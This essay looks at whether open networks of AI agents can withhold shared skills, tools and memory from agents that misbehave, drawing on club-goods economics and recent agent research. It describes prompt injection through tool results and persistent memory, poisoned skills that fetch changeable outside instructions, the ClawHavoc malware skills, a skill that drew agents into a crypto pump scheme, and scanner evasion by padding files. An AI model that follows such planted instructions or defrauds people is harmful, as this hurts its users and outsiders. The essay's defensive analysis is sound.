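# Withholding Shared Tools and Knowledge from Misbehaving AI Agents

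## Shared improvements in open networks of AI agents

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out multi-step tasks by calling tools to search, read files, run code or send messages. Much of what an agent works out during a job is lost when the job ends. Developers have started to build ways to keep and share that knowledge, so that a fix found by one person's agent can improve many others. Those other agents work for people with different aims, and some will cheat, corrupt the shared knowledge or harm outsiders. One possible response is to withhold shared tools and knowledge from agents that misbehave while keeping them available to the rest. How much this could achieve depends first on what agents share and how much they benefit from it.

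### The parts of an agent

Suppose an office worker asks an agent to go through her recent messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and list everything she needs to do. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and can be held accountable for it. Here, the operator is the worker, or her employer if the employer set the agent up.

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold or harness, turns that text into action. In the process described in *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a line of reasoning, picks a tool (say, a request for this week's messages), reads the result and reasons again, until it judges the task finished. The scaffold gives the model its tools, manages its memory and can require permission before a risky step. A good scaffold makes a large difference. In an experiment cited in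 *SemaClaw*, the software company LangChain kept the model fixed and changed only the scaffold, which raised the share of tasks completed on Terminal Bench 2.0, a test of agents, from 52.8% to 66.5%.

The tools often run elsewhere, on tool servers. A tool server is a program that offers functions such as "list messages" or "add a calendar entry" to any agent that connects to it. Many use the Model Context Protocol, a common interface that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, which lets one server work with agents from several makers.

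A skill is a folder of written instructions for a kind of task, with a main file named SKILL.md and sometimes scripts, templates or worked examples. For the Slack request, a skill might explain which messages to open and what counts as a commitment. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes skills from tools, plans and memories of past events. A tool performs one call through a fixed interface, a plan serves a single session, and a memory records what happened, whereas a skill records how to act and stays available for later jobs. The scaffold shows the agent a list of its available skills, and the agent loads whichever seems to fit the task.

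A skill is a set of files that doesn't change the model's weights, so it is easy to share between agents. *The Agent Skills Directory*, an open catalogue from the web-hosting company Vercel, offers skills for Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini, OpenClaw and other agents, and a single command installs them. A public catalogue like this is called a registry. Agents can also use a shared memory, which is a pool of notes from several agents' earlier sessions. A shared improvement is any skill, tool, scaffold or body of knowledge that raises the performance of every agent able to use it.

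### How an improvement spreads

Registries mostly hold skills that people wrote by hand. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a system from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, automates the writing, and its design shows every step by which one user's problem leads to an improvement for all users.

During the day, people use their agents as usual. SkillClaw uploads a record of each session containing the request, every tool call, every error message, the user's reactions and the final answer. The intermediate steps matter because most faults occur there, and an argument in the wrong format or a missing check can make a task fail without leaving any trace in the final answer. The system then groups the sessions by the skill they used. When the same skill succeeds for some users and fails for others, comparing their sessions shows the conditions under which it fails, which a single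 user's history rarely could.

A language model reads the successes and failures in each group and decides whether to revise the skill, write a new one or change nothing. It uses the successes to identify what a revision must preserve. At night, SkillClaw runs the old and new versions of the skill on tasks from that day in idle user environments, and a model compares the outcomes. If the new version does better, SkillClaw adds it to the shared repository, and all the agents have it by the next day.

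The Slack request is one of Ma and colleagues' cases. Their original agent fetched every message, gave each the same attention, and found the right port for the message service by trial and error. The revised skill has the agent scan previews first and open only the messages that look relevant. It also includes the correct port, so an agent that has never hit the port error now avoids it.

Ma and colleagues tested the system over six simulated days with eight concurrent users, all using Alibaba's Qwen3-Max model. The tasks came from WildClawBench, a benchmark of 60 long tasks in six categories, and they report results for four of those categories.

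| Category | Day 1 | Day 6 | Gain in points | When the score rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.01% | 60.34% | 6.33 | Day 2 |
| Search and retrieval | 22.73% | 34.55% | 11.82 | Days 2 and 4 |
| Creative synthesis | 11.57% | 21.80% | 10.23 | Day 2 |
| Safety and alignment | 24.00% | 32.00% | 8.00 | Day 5 |

Some of these gains are probably noise. In the nightly logs, the rise in search on day 4 and the rise in safety on day 5 each followed a night on which no skill text changed. The system re-ran the skills it already had, and they scored higher. These rises make up 4.55 of the 11.82 points gained in search and the entire gain in safety, although edits accepted on earlier nights may have contributed to the safety gain. The accepted edits in the safety category taught agents how to cope with failed uploads and downloads of code, which has little to do with good conduct.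 Ma and colleagues call the study small-scale.

In a narrower test with three purpose-built requests, one round of revision raised the average score from 30.4% to 72.5%. The score for saving a report rose from 28.3% to 100% because the agent had only lacked the right procedure, such as where to put the file. The score for picking deadlines out of text, which takes more judgement, rose only from 41.1% to 48.0%.

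The final line of Ma and colleagues' algorithm for SkillClaw sends the updated skills to all agents. The system tests the skills with some care before sharing them, but it doesn't check the receiving agents' past behaviour or who runs them. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026), a catalogue of design patterns, treats this approach as a general type called "collective evolution", in which developers pool evidence from many agents or users, validate the resulting updates and synchronise them into a common set. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) notes that such systems depend on "propagation control" as well as on the quality of each update. The hazards it lists are duplicate skills, inconsistent relations between skills, weak coverage and unsafe distribution, most of which are defects of the repository. Better validation does not stop a harmful agent from receiving and using a sound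 skill.

### What sharing is worth

Who gets shared skills matters, and withholding them is a penalty, only if the skills help agents noticeably. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) provides the best measurement so far of how much they help. It contains 87 tasks in eight domains, from natural science to office work. Each task comes with a set of skills that people curated for that class of problem and a test script that passes or fails the result. Li, Liu and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and scaffold on every task, three times with the skills and three times without. Each run used a fresh software container, so access to the skills was the only difference between the two conditions for a given agent and task.

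The average pass rate rose by 16.6 percentage points, from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, with gains ranging from 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 for GLM 5.1, both on the OpenHands scaffold. Gains also differed by field, at 28.8 points for natural science tasks and 9.7 for mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most where the model's training covered little of the specialised procedure.

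Skills can also raise a weaker model to the level of a stronger one that lacks them. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the lighter of the two DeepSeek models tested, passed 44.7% of the time with skills, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed 42.1% on the same scaffold without them. This is perhaps the study's most important comparison for misuse, because it means an operator with good skills can make do with a cheaper model.

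Two features of the design push the average up. Each task came with suitable skills, whereas someone browsing a registry has to find the right skill and may end up with a poor one. The maintainers also removed candidate tasks on which the conditions showed no measurable difference. The 16.6 points are best read as the gain from a good skill on tasks where skills matter, and a typical skill downloaded from a registry will help less.

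An agent without access to good skills might try to write its own. Li and colleagues tested this with three of the combinations, asking the agent to write skills for the task first and then solve it using only those. The agent scored 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points lower than with no skills at all, while curated skills added between 18.2 and 24.8 points on the same three combinations. Sometimes the agent never opened the skills it had written, sometimes writing them used up effort that the task needed, and sometimes the instructions were wrong but stated with confidence. These results are evidence against writing skills on the spot, but weaker evidence against an operator who collects experience over months, as SkillClaw does, and tests each revision before using it.

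Shared memory has a smaller and more conditional effect. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, built a system named ShareMem, in which each user's agent keeps its own notes and passes general lessons to a common pool, while personal preferences stay private. They compared it with agents that had only their own user's notes, using four models and three benchmarks:

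- On Mind2Web, which tests navigation on recorded web pages, the pool added between 2.35 and 4.10 percentage points to the share of correct steps.
- On VitaBench 2.0, a set of personalised service tasks such as deliveries and travel, it added between 1.25 and 2.46 points to average success.
- On MemoryCode, which tests whether an agent remembers a user's coding rules over many sessions, it added between 0.16 and 2.91 points.

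The shared pool mostly helped agents that lacked relevant experience. Hu and colleagues reassigned the Mind2Web tasks among their simulated users so that a user's own notes covered the website in question for none, about half or nearly all of the tasks. The pool improved scores by 4.10 points when the notes covered none of the tasks and by 1.30 when they covered about half, but scores fell by 0.13 when they covered nearly all. This suggests that an agent that has already learned the work would lose nothing if it were shut out of the pool, while a newcomer or an agent moving into unfamiliar work would lose much more.

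Growth alone does not make a shared pool more useful. When Hu and colleagues let the shared memory in MemoryCode accumulate entries without revising or deleting any, it reached between 462 and 493 entries, compared with at most 40 in the edited version, and scored 1.2 to 6.6 points lower across the three samples. The agent could retrieve only five entries at a time, so near-duplicates may have crowded out useful ones. The unrevised version also extracted its notes differently, so size may not fully explain the lower scores. Giving agents access to other users' preferences also produced lower average scores than ShareMem with all four models on both benchmarks that involve preferences. Some agents applied another user's preferences even though the notes carried the owner's name.

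The quality of contributions to a shared pool matters a lot. When Hu and colleagues replaced human demonstrations with recordings of agents' own, less reliable attempts, ShareMem lost 5.90 points, while agents relying on their own notes lost 1.53. A pool's value therefore depends on someone maintaining it, and careless or hostile contributors can make it worse for everyone.

### Open ecosystems and closed fleets

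All this matters most in an open ecosystem, a setting that nobody owns and that agents of many operators can join without one owner's permission. One example is the ecosystem around OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025 under another name. It runs on the user's own machine, works with a language model of the user's choice and takes requests through ordinary messaging apps. Within weeks, according to Zhu and colleagues, hundreds of thousands of people had connected it to their messages, email, calendars and files. Anyone may copy and change the code, and variants such as NanoClaw and ZeroClaw already exist.

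Its public registry is ClawHub. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports 33,399 skills listed there in March 2026, 65,175 in June and 68,096 in mid-July, by which time the rush had peaked. The top tenth of skills drew 46.93% of all downloads, so an improvement to a popular skill can reach a large part of the community. Improvements spread less automatically than in SkillClaw because users choose what to install, but one command then updates every skill they have.

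OpenClaw's documentation page *ClawHub* describes the registry as "open by default". Anyone can upload a skill if they have an account above a certain age on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Automated scanners check uploads, but Xiong and Zhang found that their verdicts on the same skill often conflict. Users can report a skill, and moderators can hide it or ban an abusive account. These controls govern write access, the permission to add to a shared improvement or change it, rather than read access, the permission to use one. A companion page, *How ClawHub Works*, lists public interfaces for searching the registry and downloading from it. Other catalogues that use them must link back, respect rate limits and not imply endorsement. None of these conditions concerns what the downloading agent will do with the skill.

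A company has more control over its own fleet of agents. Hu and colleagues start with an organisation where each employee has a personal copy of the same agent system. The employer can issue the accounts and keep the memory pool on its own servers. If an agent starts falsifying its reports, the employer can cut it off from the pool the same day and call in the person responsible for it. No one in the OpenClaw ecosystem has all of these powers, and skills that have already been downloaded are stored on the operators' own disks.

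*FedSkillGit* (2026) points out that most methods for improving skills assume that one party holds the experience they learn from or can access it centrally. SkillClaw is partly centralized, with a central repository but agents that users run on their own devices.

The revised Slack skill would save an intruder just as much time and prevent just as many errors. Someone who had broken into the office worker's account could use it to find out which colleagues are waiting for a payment or a document, and then write to them in her name. Her employer could keep the intruder's agent out of an internal pool once it knew of the break-in, but anyone can install the skill from an open registry. Can agents share improvements openly without also helping those that misuse them?

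## Excludability and club goods

Withholding a shared improvement from a misbehaving agent depends first on excludability, the economists' term for whether anyone can keep some people from using a good that others are using. Economists have studied excludability in roads, radio broadcasts and swimming pools. Their theory explains how a group can share a good among its members and keep everyone else out. It also offers a reason for doing so, though the usual reason doesn't fit shared skills well.

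### Four kinds of good

Excludability is how fully and how easily a provider can keep someone from using a good. Rivalry is how much one person's use of a good leaves less for others. Bread is both excludable and rival, because a baker can withhold a loaf and only one person can eat it. National defence is neither, because an army protects every resident, including those who pay no tax, and one more resident doesn't make the others less safe. Combining the two properties gives four kinds of good.

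| | Excluding people is easy | Excluding people is hard |
|---|---|---|
| One person's use leaves less for others | Private good, such as bread | Common-pool resource, such as fish in the open ocean |
| One person's use leaves as much for others | Club good, such as an uncrowded toll bridge | Public good, such as national defence |

Desmarais-Tremblay's *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods* shows that the standard definition of a public good took decades to develop, though textbooks tend to credit the idea to the economist Paul Samuelson. Samuelson's 1954 paper relied on rivalry alone, describing goods that each person can consume without reducing anyone else's consumption. Richard Musgrave, another economist, had argued since 1941 that people will try to avoid paying for a service if nobody can exclude them from it. He combined non-rivalry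 and non-excludability into one definition in 1969, and he and Peggy Musgrave published the four-way table in 1973.

Samuelson and Musgrave disagreed for years about whether excludability or non-rivalry mattered more, and their argument is relevant to AI agents. Musgrave pointed to the circus, where many people watch the same show but the owner can still sell tickets, so a market can supply it. Samuelson replied that being able to charge people doesn't make it a good idea. Even if someone could detect who was listening to the radio, a fee would discourage an extra hour of listening that costs society nothing. In an unpublished 1959 draft, he imagined a toll collector on an uncrowded road and asked, "But should we?" Musgrave eventually accepted the point.

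Samuelson's objection to exclusion applies fully to locking an honest agent out of a skill library, because one more download by that agent harms nobody. The objection has much less force when an agent uses the library to defraud people, because the download itself still harms nobody but the fraud it enables does.

### Clubs and crowding

The American economist James Buchanan published the founding theory of club goods in 1965. Samuelson had described purely private and purely collective goods, and Buchanan was interested in everything between them. His standard example was a group of people who share a swimming pool and its costs. He later called the orthodox definition of a public good "highly restrictive" in *Pure and Impure Public Goods*.

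Each new member of the pool has two effects on the existing ones. Their fees fall, because one more person is paying, and the water gets more crowded. According to Marciano (2021), in *James Buchanan*, a member is content with the size of the club when the benefit of adding one more person just equals the cost. If the members split the bill equally, the best size is the number *s* at which

*c* = *C* / *s*²

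where *C* is the total cost of the pool and *c* is what the crowding from one more person costs each existing member. The right-hand side is roughly how much everyone's fee falls when the club grows by one, from *C*/*s* to *C*/(*s* + 1).

Suppose a pool costs 20,000 a year and each additional swimmer makes it worse by 2 for everyone else. With 50 members the fee is 400, and one more member would cut it by almost 8, so the club should grow. With 200 members the fee is 100, and one more would save each of them only 0.50, so the club is too big. The saving and the crowding balance at 100 members. Buchanan also let the size of the pool vary, since a bigger pool can take more people before it feels full.

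Unlike the pool, a skill file doesn't get crowded, so *c* is zero however many agents copy it. Every additional member who shares the cost is welcome, and the best club includes everyone. For this reason, some economists reserve the term "club good" for goods that do become crowded. Crowding can justify limiting access to a busy server, but withholding a set of instructions has to be justified by what some members do with them.

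A club could adapt the condition by counting the damage that a new member is likely to do as part of *c*. However, Buchanan's basic model treats members as identical, so it can be used to work out how many people to admit but not which ones. The model also counts only costs that fall on members, so a club of agents could do well by keeping a member who pays its fee, follows the club's rules and defrauds strangers. Protecting outsiders therefore takes either a rule that the club adopts for their sake or pressure from someone else, such as a government.

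Buchanan considered conduct, but mainly that of people who avoid paying. Marciano quotes his description of club theory as "a theory of optimal exclusion, as well as one of inclusion". Buchanan thought that people in a small group adjust to one another and can usually shut out someone who won't cooperate, while people in a large group treat everybody else as part of the surroundings and have little reason to contribute. An open registry with tens of thousands of skills is much closer to the large group. He proposed defining property rights that let a club keep free riders out, and believed that flexible enough property law could make exclusion possible in "almost all imaginable cases". This is optimistic for digital files, since a legal right to exclude does not stop anyone from making a copy.

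Instead of excluding agents, a club could charge them for the harm they do, but it would have to measure that harm. Buchanan wanted drivers to pay for the road congestion they caused in the 1950s, but by 1964 he had decided that nobody could measure each driver's share of it. The harm an agent does is probably at least as hard to price. Deciding whether to admit an agent takes less information than setting an exact charge, though it still requires some way of telling good conduct from bad.

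### Excludability depends on delivery

*The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2020) explains that Vincent and Elinor Ostrom, two political scientists who studied how communities manage shared resources, treated excludability as a matter of degree that depends on the technology and institutions of the time. On this view, the excludability of instructions also depends on those conditions and is not fixed by nature. For example, a television company that scrambles its signal and rents out decoders turns a public good into a club good without changing its programmes.

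Elinor Ostrom later applied the same approach to information. Hess and Ostrom (2003), in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, observe that digital technology can widen or restrict access to information, and that it lets firms claim resources people used to hold in common. They also criticise the biologist Garrett Hardin for writing as though every jointly owned pasture were open to all. His 1968 essay on the "tragedy of the commons" imagined a pasture that anyone could use until overgrazing ruined it. Villagers can own a pasture together and still keep strangers' cattle off it, so whether it is open to all depends on the rules for using it rather than on the land itself.

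Governments can change excludability too. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, notes that some people describe AI itself as a global public good. It adds that US moves in January 2025 to restrict the transfer of AI technology abroad may undermine that description, because they shut some countries out.

How easily a provider can exclude an agent from a shared resource depends mainly on whether the agent's operator receives a copy or has to return to the provider for each use.

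| Resource | Does one agent's use leave less for others? | What the provider can refuse | Usual kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable skill | No | The first download, but not the use of an existing copy | Public good in an open registry |
| Hosted tool | Only when the server is busy | Every call | Club good |
| Live knowledge base | Only when the server is busy | Every new query, but not the use of saved answers | Club good |
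| Stream of updates | No | Later versions, but not earlier ones | Club good if the provider checks who receives them |
| Scaffold code | No | Nothing once the code is public, or every session if the vendor runs it | Public good if open source, club good if hosted |
| Computing time | Yes | Every job | Private good |

Computing time is the simplest case, because refusing a defector's job frees the machine for someone else's. Withholding a skill file leaves no more for anyone else, so the only possible benefit is a change in what the defector does.

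Providers have the most control over a non-rival good when they offer it as a hosted tool. They can treat two operators differently even if both use the same model and scaffold. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) use the term "agent instance" for an agent as it runs for one particular user, with its own history, memory and tools. They argue that instances may deserve different treatment because their users and behaviour differ, and that limiting an agent's interactions limits the harm it can do. The second argument is persuasive for a tool that the agent must contact for each use, but less so for a downloaded skill, which works without further contact with its source.

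The same improvement can move from one row of the table to another. The skill for finding tasks in Slack messages, for example, is a folder that anyone can copy when it is in a registry. Its maker could instead keep the folder on a server, have users send in their messages and return only the list of tasks. The maker could then refuse service to an operator caught using the lists for fraud.

To give the maker that control, the office worker would have to send her private messages to another company, and her agent would stop working whenever the server did. The maker would have to pay for a model to process every request, whereas an extra copy of a folder costs almost nothing. Making the skill excludable this way also makes it partly rival, since each request uses computing time. The maker could more cheaply require an account before the first download, but would then have no control over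 what happens to the copy.

Running a gate also takes work, such as reviewing accounts, investigating complaints and deciding who has broken the rules. Hess and Ostrom point out that everyone in a community benefits from monitoring and sanctions whether or not they contribute to them, so each member has a reason to leave the work to others. A company that sells access to a hosted tool can pay for the gate out of its fees. A free registry has no such income, and if keeping defectors out is a greater burden than the harm they would do, it should leave the good open even when it could close it.

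### Read access and write access

Today's registries, including ClawHub, mostly restrict write access (who can add or change things) and leave read access open. Wikipedia administrators can likewise block a vandal from editing, but the vandal can still read every article.

Restricting read access and restricting write access prevent different kinds of harm. Poisoning a pool, for instance by uploading a skill that steals passwords, requires write access, so revoking it takes away the means of attack. A ban on uploading does not stop someone from using a good skill to defraud strangers, because that requires only read access.

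Some systems tie permission to use a pool to permission to contribute to it. SkillClaw, the Alibaba system that revises skills overnight, learns from records of its users' sessions, so every agent that uses the skills also supplies material for improving them. Shutting out a defector would protect the pool from misleading records, but it would also remove any useful records from that agent's ordinary work. Where the permissions are separate, an operator can use a pool heavily without ever contributing. A write ban is then an especially weak penalty, because most people who use a public catalogue don't plan to publish in it.

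A provider can also grant either permission in part. It might let an unknown agent search a catalogue but not download from it, or call a tool ten times a day but not ten thousand. It might accept proposed changes from anyone but let only a few trusted people approve them. These partial limits can slow a defector without cutting off newcomers completely.

### The case for exclusion

In what follows, defection means conduct that breaks the rules of a shared pool, or that harms others for the gain of the agent or its operator. The argument for withholding shared improvements from agents that defect rests on six premises:

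1. The improvement helps defectors to do harm or to make a profit.
2. Someone can detect defection reliably enough to act on it.
3. Losing access either deters defection or contains the harm that a defector can do.
4. The exclusion stays with the party responsible, even if that party returns under a new name.
5. Defectors cannot get the same improvement, or a good substitute, some other way.
6. The harm prevented is greater than the cost of the gate and the loss to honest users.

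Suppose an open ecosystem has 1,000 agents, of which 50 defect, and all of them use a shared library of skills and tools. If the library is worth 10 units per agent in each period, compared with working without it, it produces 10,000 units per period, 9,500 for honest agents and 500 for defectors. If the library's managers only ban the defectors from contributing, the defectors keep all 500 units. If the managers also stop them from reading, and make no mistakes, the defectors lose the 500 units and the honest agents lose nothing.

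The 500 units measure what defectors gain from the library, which can differ greatly from the harm they do. A thief may gain 10 units from a fraud in which its victims lose 100. Some of a defector's 10 units may also come from lawful work that harms nobody. The example also simplifies by giving every agent the same benefit, whereas in Hu and colleagues' experiments the gains depended on how well an agent already knew the work.

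Weaknesses in several premises compound quickly, even if none looks disastrous on its own. Suppose that the managers detect half of the defectors, that exclusion remains effective against half of those detected, and that half of those still excluded have no other source for the library. Only about 6 of the 50 defectors would go without it, losing about 60 of the 500 units. Later sections cover the second to sixth premises, where most of the practical difficulties lie. The first can be tested on two items that a library might contain.

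#### A translation skill

Suppose the library has a skill for translating business letters between Portuguese and English, with the correct terms for invoices and contracts. A fraudster could use it to send convincing payment demands to companies abroad. This may seem to show that the skill helps defectors and that the first premise holds.

How much it helps to withhold the skill, however, depends on what the fraudster can do without it. Large language models already translate well between widely used languages, and Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most with procedures a model hasn't learned. Withholding this translation skill might leave a few clumsy phrases in the letters, but most of the frauds would go ahead. Withholding a skill for a language with little written text could make a bigger difference, because a fraudster might have no other way to reach its speakers.

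Withholding the skill could still work as a penalty. If the fraudster also runs an honest translation business, it might lose customers without the skill. Withholding an improvement can deter defectors as long as they value it, whatever they use it for, but it can contain harm only if the improvement contributes to that harm. The translation example therefore gives some support to withholding as a deterrent and very little to withholding as containment.

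#### A tool for finding software flaws

Suppose the library includes a hosted tool that searches programs for security flaws and writes a working attack for each one it finds. A programmer who maintains the software can use the attack to confirm the flaw and then check the repair, but a criminal can use it to break in. The improvement supplies a large part of what the crime requires, so the first premise is much stronger here.

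The tool may also bring new people into the business. If it makes up for a weaker model, as good skills did in Li and colleagues' tests, criminals with small budgets would gain abilities that only better-funded ones have now.

This case is hard because the tool is useful to defenders. Blomquist and colleagues describe a general tension between sharing safety advances and limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities, because some safety measures also make AI systems more capable. If the library withholds the tool from too many maintainers, flaws in their software will stay open to criminals who find them by other means.

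How far the premise holds depends on the tool's design. One version might search only code that the operator has proved it controls, and report the faulty line without writing an attack. This would keep much of the tool's value for maintainers and give an attacker very little. Timing also matters, because an attack stops working on a system once its owner has installed the repair. A provider could partly exclude attackers by showing a new flaw to the maintainers first and to everyone else some weeks later.

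Given these two items, a single access rule for the whole library may not be best. Suppose a typical agent gets 10 units of benefit from the library, only 1 of them from the flaw-finding tool, but the tool accounts for most of the harm that defectors do with the library. Withholding only the tool would prevent most of that harm, and an honest agent shut out by mistake would lose 1 unit instead of 10. It would also be a mild punishment, because defectors would keep the other 9. Managers who mainly want to contain harm can therefore restrict only the few dangerous items, but those who hope to deter defection have to threaten to withhold more of the library.

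## Defection and how reliably it can be detected

Managers who withhold a dangerous tool or a whole library have to decide which agents to withhold it from. A mistake either leaves a defector with access or shuts out an agent that did nothing wrong (a false exclusion). Managers therefore need to know what counts as defection, who is responsible for it and how far they can trust the evidence.

### Four kinds of defection

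Defection in a shared pool takes four main forms, and loss of access suits some of them much better than others.

| Conduct | Who is worse off | Response that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Using without contributing | Often nobody | Usually none |
| Overusing a crowded resource | Users who have to wait | A limit on use |
| Poisoning the pool | Everyone who relies on it | Loss of write access |
| Using a shared tool to harm outsiders | People outside the pool | Loss of read access to that tool |

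An agent that downloads the Slack skill and never publishes anything takes nothing away from other users. Its operator may have nothing useful to add, and requiring contributions could make the pool worse, because less reliable ones lowered scores in Hu and colleagues' experiments. Such free riding is harmful only if it discourages people from writing and maintaining skills. A pool can reasonably require contributions in exchange for access, but an operator who declines those terms harms nobody.

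Overuse is a problem only for crowded resources, such as a busy server. A cap on everyone's calls is usually enough to prevent it, and managers then don't have to work out whether a heavy user is greedy or just has a lot of work.

A poisoner who has lost write access cannot damage the pool any further. Losing read access too would probably matter little to someone who joined only to spread malware.

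Misconduct is hardest to detect when it harms outsiders, because they may not know where to report it. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a ClawHub skill called letssendit that recruited other people's agents into a financial scheme. Agents that installed it sent cryptocurrency to the scheme operator's wallet, and the operator bought a new token at the lowest price before giving any to the agents. Once the token went on public sale, the operator could sell at a profit to outside buyers who mistook the agents' coordinated activity for real demand. Those buyers might never have heard of ClawHub, so they would be unlikely to report the skill.

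### Harm without defection

An agent can cause harm that nobody intended. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) examines contamination between users whose agents share stored information. Suppose the office worker's agent notes that the monthly report goes to Priya, and a shared memory passes the note to a colleague's agent. That agent then sends Priya a confidential report from another department. The log might look identical to that of a deliberate leak. The pool may need to quarantine the faulty agent until somebody repairs it, but the threat of exclusion could not have deterred a mistake that nobody knew about.

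Honest disagreement between agents can look like sabotage. One operator's agent might rewrite the shared skill for reading Slack so that it opens every message, because previews sometimes leave out a commitment. Another operator's agent might change it back to save time. Each undoes the other's work, but both are trying to improve the skill.

In a hijacking, an agent follows instructions that a stranger has planted in something it reads. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) reports that agents which mostly resist such attacks within a single interaction remain vulnerable when the instruction stays in storage and an unrelated request triggers it much later. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes how a compromised assistant could also copy the instruction into a document, where another person's assistant could read it and store it in its own memory.

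*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured how often one planted instruction affects an agent's later work. The agent did a series of office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, each in a fresh session, with one of five memory systems carrying notes between sessions. During the first task, the researchers added a malicious instruction to one tool result, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. When all the tasks came from one field, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did what the attacker wanted in 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. After the researchers had another model tune the instruction to each memory system, the range was 9% to 46%.

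A fuller memory weakened the attack. When the agent started with about 50 earlier conversations in memory and worked across several fields, it carried out the attacker's aim in at most 5.3% of later tasks. With the Memora memory system, 45% of runs still included at least one such task. An agent that misbehaves in one task out of twenty will pass most spot checks, and the tool result that corrupted it may have come many sessions earlier. Each of these agents had its own memory, but a shared pool could expose many agents to the same instruction.

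### A well-behaved agent with a poisoned skill

Suppose the office worker installs a popular slide-design skill that tells her agent to check a web page for the latest guidance. Her agent works well for months. Then the skill's publisher changes the page, and the agent starts sending false payment demands to her contacts.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) reports that security researchers at Air Security gained control of more than 26,000 agents in June 2026. The team submitted a skill to a community repository, where the maintainers reviewed and accepted it. The team then advertised the skill on Instagram to people without technical training. The skill's files contained nothing malicious, and every scanner applied to the skill gave it a clean result. The files linked to a documentation page that the team controlled, and the team added harmful instructions to that page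 only after the skill had passed review. The team also found that 17,822 of 142,836 published skills direct agents to outside instructions that could be changed in the same way.

In the office worker's case, at least five parties could take the blame:

- **The running instance** sent the messages, so suspending it would stop them, but it would behave well again without the skill and anything the skill had left in its memory.
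- **The model** followed instructions that it should have treated with suspicion. Banning every agent that uses the same model would shut out a huge number of honest operators.
- **The scaffold** let text from a web page direct the agent's actions, which is a weakness for its developer to fix.
- **The operator** installed the skill, but neither the reviewers nor the scanners had found anything wrong with it.
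- **The skill's publisher** chose to do harm and stood to gain from it.

The publisher is the defector. The managers could justifiably suspend the office worker's access to any tool her agent is misusing, but only to contain the problem, not to punish her. A complete ban might even prolong the problem if it kept her from downloading a corrected skill.

Other cases have no such clear culprit. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) describes skills that are harmless separately but dangerous in combination, for instance when one skill's misleading output triggers a risky action by another. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) notes that people who review failures in teams of agents often disagree about which agent caused them. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for assigning blame, can hold the agent whose job was to catch an error responsible instead of the agent that made it. *Rethinking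 Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) questions the usual assumption that every failure has one correct explanation.

For decisions about access, the operator is usually the best party to hold responsible, because an operator can repair an agent, replace its model or remove a skill, and can respond to a threat of sanctions. (Whether the models themselves tend to defect is a separate question, which researchers test in games.) It would be fair to sanction operators for harm they chose or allowed to continue after a warning. A warning also produces evidence, because an innocent operator has good reason to fix the problem, while a fraudster will probably carry on or disappear. Waiting for the operator's response takes time, so the managers may have to suspend a dangerous agent in the meantime.

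### ClawHavoc

The attackers behind ClawHavoc, a campaign against ClawHub in early 2026, were defectors by any reasonable definition. They published skills disguised as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube summarisers and other useful tools. The instructions typically listed a "prerequisite" to install, which was malware that stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

The security company Koi published the first count of malicious skills in *clawhavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026), after checking every skill then on ClawHub. The malware-checking service VirusTotal (2026) and the Chinese security company Antiy, in *ClawHavoc*, soon published their own figures.

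| Date in 2026 | Source | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Koi | 341 of 2,857, with 335 from one campaign |
| 2 February | VirusTotal | 314 from one account |
| 5 February | Antiy | 1,184 from 12 accounts |
| 16 February | Koi | 824 of more than 10,700 |

These figures can't be read as a single trend, because Antiy counted packages in ClawHub's historical repository, including many that the site had already removed. Between Koi's two counts, the number of malicious skills more than doubled, but their share of the registry fell from 12% to about 8%.

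Publishers needed little more than a week-old GitHub account, and Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) note in *ASTELD* that the project did not require code review for submissions. Two accounts supplied 90% of the packages that Antiy found. One of them, hightower6eu, released 354 skills on 31 January alone.

An account that publishes hundreds of skills in a day stands out even if nobody reads them. A limit on uploads might have slowed this campaign more than any inspection of the files, although attackers could easily respond by opening more accounts. The accounts may also be poor evidence of who was responsible. PolySwarm, another security company, thinks some of them may have belonged to other people before the attackers took control.

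ClawHub responded by hiding any skill that three users reported, and later by adding automated scanners. Between February and May, Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two used the same fake-prerequisite trick as ClawHavoc, and one of those had passed ClawHub's audit. Another had 22 megabytes of filler in one file, which made the file too large for many scanners to process.

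Auditors also disagree about how common bad skills are. *ClawdPwned* identifies 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556, or about 2%, compared with the 12% in Koi's first count. Guo and colleagues report that more than 90% of highly popular skills failed their audit, which looked for many kinds of risky behaviour as well as malware. The audits used different samples and standards. A rule against "unsafe" skills could therefore affect a few publishers or nearly all of them, depending on how the managers define "unsafe".

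### How well scanners work

Xiong and Zhang provide the most direct test of ClawHub's scanners. One scanner uses a language model to read the skill, another searches its contents for suspicious patterns without running it, and the third is VirusTotal, which combines the results of many security products. All three gave a usable verdict on 61,990 of the 65,175 skills listed in June 2026. Of these, 24,148 were flagged by at least one scanner but only 446 by all three, so the scanners disagreed on 23,702, or 38%.

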